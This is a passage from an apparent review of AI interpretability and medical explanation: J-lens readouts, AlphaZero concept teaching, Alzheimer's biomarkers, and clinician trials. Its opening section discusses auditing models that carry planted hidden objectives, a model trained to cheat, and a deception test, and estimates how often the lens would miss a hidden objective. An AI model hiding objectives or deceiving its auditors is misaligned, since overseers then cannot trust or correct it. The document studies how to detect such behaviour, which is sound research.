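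Conversely, the lens can list a word that has no bearing on the task. "Spanish" appeared whenever Sonnet read a Spanish passage, regardless of the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the language Sonnet named and the author it gave as an example, but Sonnet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, describes this as two routes for using the same fact and says the intervention disrupts only one of them.

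Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space. One of their experiments suggests that learned behaviour can partly bypass it. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on honesty whenever someone interrupted it to ask for one. The training also made it more honest when nobody interrupted, and reduced its score on a deception test from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the vectors for 63 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score only to 0.23. The rest of the improvement may depend on other words in the lens, or on changes the lens does not capture.

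The lens has further limits:

- **Layers.** Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the last few layers show little except the next token. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it.
- **Vocabulary.** The lens can name only what a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all.
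- **Relations.** A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not say how they are connected. It could not show who was deceiving whom.

About 25 J-space vectors are active at a time, but Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that this may overstate the number of ideas, because several words can describe one object or scene. Later tests supported this point. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained in the lens at once across all layers, and one or two at any single layer.

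A readout without warning signs is reassuring only to the extent that the lens can detect hidden objectives. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that the lens reveals 60% of those objectives and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models, 90 are sound and 4 have an objective that the lens misses, so a clean readout lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 4 ÷ 94, or about 4%. If the lens reveals only 10% of hidden objectives, the probability remains about 9%. Nobody knows the lens's real detection rate. Researchers planted the objectives in the models used to test it, and an objective that arose by accident might leave fewer traces. Even in the model trained to cheat, the lens showed no warning signs on prompts that did not involve code, so an auditor who tried only those prompts would have found nothing.

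Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the same point to Heaven for MIT Technology Review in July 2026. He had tried the lens and welcomed it, but noted that it may miss something that is present. "For auditing, you probably want more of a guarantee," he said.

### Replications and the J++ lens

Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind had reproduced all the core findings on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026). *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, judges the lens useful but limited as a source of hypotheses for audits. It accepts that the J-space is significant, whether or not the comparison with a global workspace holds, but warns against reading too much into interpretations made after the results are known.

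An attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, a far smaller and older model, failed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. In each of the first seven, the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The replication averaged over only 30 texts, and then 150, instead of about 1,000. A small sample leaves more of each text's peculiarities in the average, but going from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, so the lens may work less well on small models.

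Newer versions show that the original J-lens misses things even in models where it works. *R-Lens* changes how gradients pass back through the network, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse-tag heat maps. Its readouts are clearer in early layers and sometimes reveal relevant concepts that the J-lens missed entirely.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented the J++ lens, which also uses the R-lens rules. The original lens weights all token positions equally in its average, but some contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning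 more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

The J++ lens still applies one matrix per layer and ranks single tokens, so it cannot express relations between concepts either. It finds more of the intermediate steps in a reasoning test, but this does not show how often it would miss a hidden objective, because researchers can usually work out in advance which steps a question requires.

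## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero's activations and taught to grandmasters

The J-lens lists words, so it may miss an idea that people have no word for. Chess is a good place to look for such ideas, because people have written about the game for centuries and computers now play it far better than people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached that level by training on games against itself, without using any human games.

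In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many familiar chess concepts emerge in AlphaZero's activations during training. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched instead for ideas that the best human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

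The researchers concentrated on late layers. Using 17,184 positions, they counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, positions from grandmasters' games covered 7,857 directions and positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269, so AlphaZero's games might contain something extra. Results from another chess network also support the focus on late layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. This drop does not prove that the deeper layers hold ideas unknown to people. Linear probes of Othello-GPT also did badly until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

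### A direction that separates the chosen line from a worse one

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win, and the search uses those figures to explore sequences of moves, called lines. AlphaZero plays the first move of the line the search rates highest, but the search also records the lower-rated lines.

Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along the chosen line and along a worse one. They then looked for a direction v that scores the chosen line higher at every step:

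v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the method takes the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours directions that use few activations.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and each line is two moves long.

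| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

A direction of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so we require the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the worse line after each move. The smallest direction that does this is (0.5, 0). It gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and then 2, and the worse line 0.5 and then 1. The direction (0.6, 0.1) would also work, but its total size is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The second activation gets zero weight because it is higher in the chosen line after one move and lower after the next.

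The researchers compared each chosen line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equal. They reversed the inequality to find plans that prevent something. To find ideas AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker.

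Any other position is an example of the concept if the same direction favours the chosen line at every step. These examples can serve as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Removing what cannot be taught or is not new

A direction found this way may be meaningless, because layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and with that many, some direction will separate almost any two lines of play. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if it helped another network play.

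The pupil was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest copy whose preferred move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the test positions, so that it could play chess but had not learned the concept. They trained it on some of the examples to imitate the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on examples it had not seen. For the concepts they kept, this pupil improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

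They then tested whether each remaining concept was new relative to human games. From the activations on grandmasters' games they extracted a set of basic directions, and tried to rebuild the concept's direction by adding together k of them. They did the same with AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if this score was positive for every k tested, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

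The novelty score measures how well a direction fits two collections of games. An idea can be rare in human games even if players know it, because they may think it too risky or seldom reach positions where it applies. Giving grandmasters a position that calls for the idea tests more directly whether they know it.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four participants were current or former holders of world chess titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The experiment had three phases:

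1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles along with the lines that AlphaZero had chosen.
3. The player solved four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer early version of the study, allots two hours to the first phase, one to the second and two to the third. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, unless they chose it for the wrong reason.

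| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

(The 2025 paper prints the last result as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 points fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the 2023 version.)

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

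In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The detour matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen, normally valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, normally valued at six together. The sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and it would lose without that move. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of four after studying AlphaZero's lines.

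### How much the scores can bear

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and increased by 11 puzzles in total, the standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.32. If the score on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

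A larger study would also need a control group that takes the final test without studying AlphaZero's lines, or after studying its lines in randomly chosen positions. This experiment had neither, so it cannot show whether players improved because they learned a particular concept, warmed up, or got easier puzzles the second time. They may also have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players this strong already look for unusual ideas.

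In the paper's own experiment with networks, student networks trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than those trained on random positions did. The examples were evidently good training material in general, and they may have been for the grandmasters too.

### Learning an idea that nobody has stated

Even so, the grandmasters' experiment is a harder test than asking someone whether a readout looks sensible. A radiologist may approve of a heat map that has nothing to do with the diagnosis, but if a direction picked out unrelated positions, studying them would not help a chess player solve new puzzles. The players also never received a label for the direction, so a wrong one could not have misled them.

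The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, and had to work out what the examples shared. In another puzzle for the bishop concept, AlphaZero moves its queen one step in front of its own back row. The grandmaster explained that the move stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance beside White's own king, which is "not natural". The grandmaster's reasons are good, but nothing in the experiment shows that AlphaZero's network represents them. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. To find out, they mapped how the concept relates to ones with known labels, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are suggestive but fall far short of defining the concept.

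So the players could learn to use an idea that neither they nor the researchers could fully put into words. The physicians who questioned the Digitalis Therapy Advisor needed a stated reason because they could not compare both doses on the same patient, but a chess player can explore both moves. Anyone who doubts the bishop's detour can play out the queen sacrifice with and without the pawn on h6, or have a different chess program search the position. That gives a reason to think the move is right, independently of how AlphaZero chose it.

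The puzzle scores measure only agreement with AlphaZero. If AlphaZero's move had been a mistake, a player who chose it would still have scored a point. This is a small worry because AlphaZero is so much stronger than the grandmasters, and in the 2023 version of the paper Schut and colleagues checked the positions by having AlphaZero play them out against itself. But nobody measured whether the grandmasters won more games afterward.

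The teaching results also don't show whether the directions cause AlphaZero's choices. The 2023 version includes a steering test, but it used concepts that people had already named.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Tom McGrath, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, is now at Goodfire, which has similarly tried to learn from a medical network, Pleiades, made by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA and on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Researchers at Prima Mente used its activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. Their training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

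In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of a classifier for Alzheimer's. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was a surprise because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation.

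This led to the claim that fragment lengths alone help to identify people with Alzheimer's, which the researchers could test without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data and built a simple weighted-sum classifier from them. They then applied it to 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they built classifiers the same way from the kinds of signal earlier researchers had reported.

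| Signal | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing even at the bottom of its interval. But the intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from 25 people whether length is really a better signal than methylation.

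Other brain diseases might alter fragment lengths too, so the researchers tested their final classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, no better than chance. A signal specific to Alzheimer's would explain this result, but so could a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected that was absent from the Parkinson's data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or merely accompany something else that differed between patients and controls, as the chest drain accompanied a collapsed lung. Larger trials are under way.

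### Biological labels that held up less well

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, reported that one of its sparse autoencoder features marks prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested that label on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

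Results for individual genomes varied a lot around the average. In some, the feature was active in the prophages and almost nowhere else, while in others it was noisy throughout or active mainly in the wrong places. A biologist who had seen only a few clean examples would have trusted the label too much.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied two models of gene activity in individual cells. He removed features from the models, measured how later features responded, and compared the results with laboratory experiments that turn down one gene at a time in real cells. The direction of the effect matched only 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which.

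## Doctors shown an AI diagnosis with an explanation

Kendiukhov could check what his models represented against laboratory experiments on real cells. A doctor who receives an AI model's diagnosis, with a heat map or a paragraph of reasons, often has only the patient's records and a few minutes to check it. Researchers have run several experiments to test whether the explanation makes doctors more accurate.

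### Heat maps from a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, these clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging gases properly. Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure.

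The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's estimate for each disease. For three of those six, all the estimates came from a standard model, and for the other three, one estimate came from a biased model. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, and each clinician saw one of them. The first always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and the second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of at least 30. The third rated COPD as highly likely whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps for the models' estimates.

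Baseline accuracy was 73.0%.

| | Accuracy | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), one of several works that count this trial against explanation, gives only the 9.1-point loss with the maps. The loss was larger without them, so the trial is evidence that the maps failed to help, not that they did harm.

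The "pneumonia" model had actually been trained to predict age, and its maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant this fault to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of these maps for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The colour lies outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia.

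To catch the fault, a clinician had to know that the colour marked what the model had relied on, notice that it covered bone, and dismiss the estimate as worthless instead of assuming the model had found something they had missed. Many were poorly prepared for that last step. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The participants also saw only three patients with biased estimates, whereas the researchers who audited the COVID-19 classifiers had found that problems become clear only after looking at many images. The maps gave them no alternative diagnosis either. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect from models that always erred towards "highly likely".

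The trial resembles the test of warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed. The clinicians' trust did not fall enough when the model got worse, with or without the maps. But the trial was a web survey without real patients, and the participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34.

### Marked images and comparable cases

A Johns Hopkins University-led team compared two kinds of explanation with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", supposedly an AI tool as good as an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice and the explanations, and the advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the important areas of the image, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own.

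| | Boxes on the image | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on correct advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes made physicians faster overall and more accurate when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The team also measured "simple trust", or how quickly a physician came to agree with the advice. Boxes increased simple trust by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their own confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so these ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

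When the tool's advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if its stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only if it was high.

Every physician got some explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either kind was better than none, or whether the explanations caused the low accuracy on wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

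### When more acceptance means fewer errors

Doctors rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Many explanations make doctors more likely to accept both, and whether that helps depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose a model advises a doctor on 100 patients. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 70% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, these figures rise to 80% and 75%. For simplicity, assume that the doctor finds the right diagnosis after rejecting wrong advice and gets it wrong after rejecting correct advice.

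| | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 80 times, no explanation | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Model right 80 times, explanation | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Model right 60 times, no explanation | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Model right 60 times, explanation | 12 | 30 | 42 |

The same explanations prevent three errors with the better model and add four with the worse one. In general, let p be the share of advice that is correct, g the rise in acceptance of correct advice, and h the rise in acceptance of wrong advice. Errors fall when

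p × g > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h ÷ (g + h)

Here g is 10 points and h is 25, so the model must be right more than 25 ÷ 35, or about 71%, of the time.

Even with the better model, the doctor has become worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 20 points to 5. Errors fell only because the doctor deferred more often to a model that was usually right, and a doctor who accepted everything would have made only 20 errors. If researchers report only overall accuracy, an explanation can therefore seem to have improved doctors' judgement when it has only made them defer more.

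The threshold also applies separately to each group of patients. A model that diagnoses 80% of all patients correctly may be wrong about most of those older than 80, and a persuasive explanation will lead doctors to make more errors with that group.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both effects with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students chose medicines for patients in 15 written cases, stating how likely each of five options was to be right before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was correct about 73% of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when it was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, an average gain of

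0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same for other models, explanations would do more harm than good only with a model that was right less than 44% of the time. But the effects varied considerably between students. Among competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when the advice was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to GPT-4o writing equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers. Students who saw explanations adjusted their views as if the model's accuracy were 88.2% when its answer was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both higher than its actual accuracy. Giving probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, did not make the students more cautious. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered the students' accuracy by 6.6 points in this format, compared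 with 3.1 points when the model named one medicine. The researchers estimate that showing explanations only when the model is very confident would be more valuable than always showing them.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

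Its figures support only part of that conclusion. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not, so the radiologists shown the reasoning had better advice. Their advantage remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers kept only cases in which every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of those in the plain format, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. Compared with a plain diagnosis, the reasoning mostly made them more willing to accept good advice. It did look much safer than a list of five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer between 63% and 80% of the time.

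*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) looked at differences between individuals. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation added. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3, though the second drop could have been due to chance. When the explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

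Because these estimates were numbers and not diagnoses, Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if participants relied on the model when its estimate was closer than their own and didn't rely on it when it wasn't. The share of appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, again not a significant change. With explanations, participants were more than twice as likely to ignore a better estimate as to follow a worse one. The model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days. In Spitzer's experiment too, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

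Reviews of the wider literature find the same small and uneven effects. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on many kinds of decision, including medical ones. Among 7,706 participants, explanations added little to the benefit of seeing the AI's answer alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate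 alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions and 88.5% accurate when they also had heat maps. The further gain from heat maps was not significant.

Some individual results are better. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on images with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explainable AI and 79.1% with unexplained AI. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. The form of the explanation may also matter. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners, found that written explanations of chest X-ray advice caused significant over-reliance, and that adding heat maps reduced it.

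In Haag's meta-analysis and in the ultrasound and brain-scan studies, most of the benefit came from the model's answer. In Spitzer's experiment, a diagnosis alone raised accuracy by only 5.0 points, which could have been chance, and adding the reasoning raised it by more than another 5.0 points. The studies differ on how much an explanation adds, and they provide little evidence that it helps doctors reject wrong advice.

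### Trusting the track record

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a model has proved accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Plausible theories of disease have also led doctors to give treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful.

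In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued that current explanation methods cannot reliably show whether a decision about an individual patient is sound. They recommended thorough testing, inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, as "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). The trials strengthen their case. If a well-tested model outperforms the doctors who use it, they will often be wrong to overrule it because its explanation seems odd.

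The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a classifier's performance may depend on the scanner, the image processing or the mix of patients. The chest X-ray networks had excellent records but did worse when tested elsewhere. An average can also hide a group for whom the model fails. For example, an overall score for Jabbour's pneumonia model might have hidden its errors about people over 80.

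Supporters of testing can answer that this calls for better tests, with separate results for each group and hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask about an AI tool, including whether anyone has studied it on patients like theirs and what happens when it is wrong. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) want to give physicians "reliability metadata" to help them judge how far to trust a recommendation. One example would be a record of the model's past accuracy on similar patients. But for rare conditions and unusual patients, there may be too few past cases for such a record to be useful.

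### Models simple enough to read

For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends inherently interpretable models over unexplained models or models with explanations added afterwards. People can read an interpretable model directly, because it might be a short list of rules or a score that adds a few points for each risk factor. She argued in 2019 that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful items such as age and blood pressure.

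A readable model, unlike a heat map, lets hospital staff see the exact weight on every factor, object to one before anyone uses the model on a patient, and work out by hand what would change a result. But a readable rule can still be wrong, as the loan network and the Digitalis Therapy Advisor showed.

X-rays and scans are harder for this approach because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group helped to develop one solution, a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of its training images. Nicolson and colleagues tested a model of this type. Its explanations were part of how it reached its estimates, so they were more likely to be faithful than most heat maps, but they brought no significant improvement. Some participants found them confusing or noticed that the model did not assess scans the way a clinician would. With only ten participants, the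 study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does show that users can find a model hard to interpret even when it was designed to be interpretable.

### Noticing the exception

Others defend explanations because a doctor may have information about a patient that the model lacks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that Deasy and colleagues built to predict deaths in intensive care. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. This may well have been accurate in the hospital that supplied the data, where families perhaps called a priest when a patient was dying. But if a patient's brother is a priest who visits every day, a doctor who sees "priest's visit" among the reasons for a high risk score knows to discount it. The doctor could not have learned this from the model's average accuracy.

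The people who noticed the priest were studying the model, not treating a patient. Jabbour's clinicians had a comparable clue in the highlighted bones but were still misled. Khanna's students also did worse when the advice was wrong, even though they had written reasons, which should be easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of colour. GPT-4o's paragraphs gave medical arguments for its answer but didn't record what had produced it, so if something like a priest's visit had swayed the model, its explanation might not have mentioned it.

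Some evidence suggests that doctors can use explanations to catch errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did in experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, one kind of explanation let readers find mistakes by checking individual lesions against the scan, but didn't let them check how the system had combined those lesions into a stage.

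## Explanations designed to win acceptance

Those trials tested whether explanations make doctors more accurate. The builders of the first medical expert systems also wanted explanations so that doctors would accept the advice at all.

### From debugging tool to sales argument

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for infections. Its first explanation feature was a command for programmers, RULE, which displayed the LISP code for the rule that had prompted the system's latest question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes how the team realised at its weekly meetings that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. In a later version, a physician could type WHY repeatedly to trace the reasoning up to the system's main goal, or HOW to go down another branch.

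The chapter lists five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It closely links the last two. Physicians who find the system's reasoning sensible on several test cases will be more willing to trust it on new ones. Because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, they sometimes need to be persuaded that the advice is appropriate. The builders also wanted to show users that the system responds to differences between cases.

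Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2. Explaining its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked 14th, at −0.45. This doesn't show that physicians cared more about explanation than accuracy, because that item described perfect accuracy and no other item described a lesser standard, such as the accuracy of a good specialist. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. Still, the ranking gave anyone hoping to get such a program into hospitals a reason to work on its explanations.

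Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether explanations change professionals' minds. Twenty practising auditors evaluated a simulated expert system's conclusions, which were accompanied by three kinds of explanation. A trace lists the steps the system took, as MYCIN's explanations did. A justification, the kind XPLAIN added to the digitalis program, gives the reasons behind a step. A strategy explanation describes the overall plan for solving the problem. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs the most.

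Ye and Johnson expect the same in other fields where decisions are consequential and hard to verify. In those fields, a wrongly persuaded professional is also least likely to find out. A change in belief shows that a justification is persuasive, but it may also persuade people when the advice is unsound.

### Reasons that carry no information

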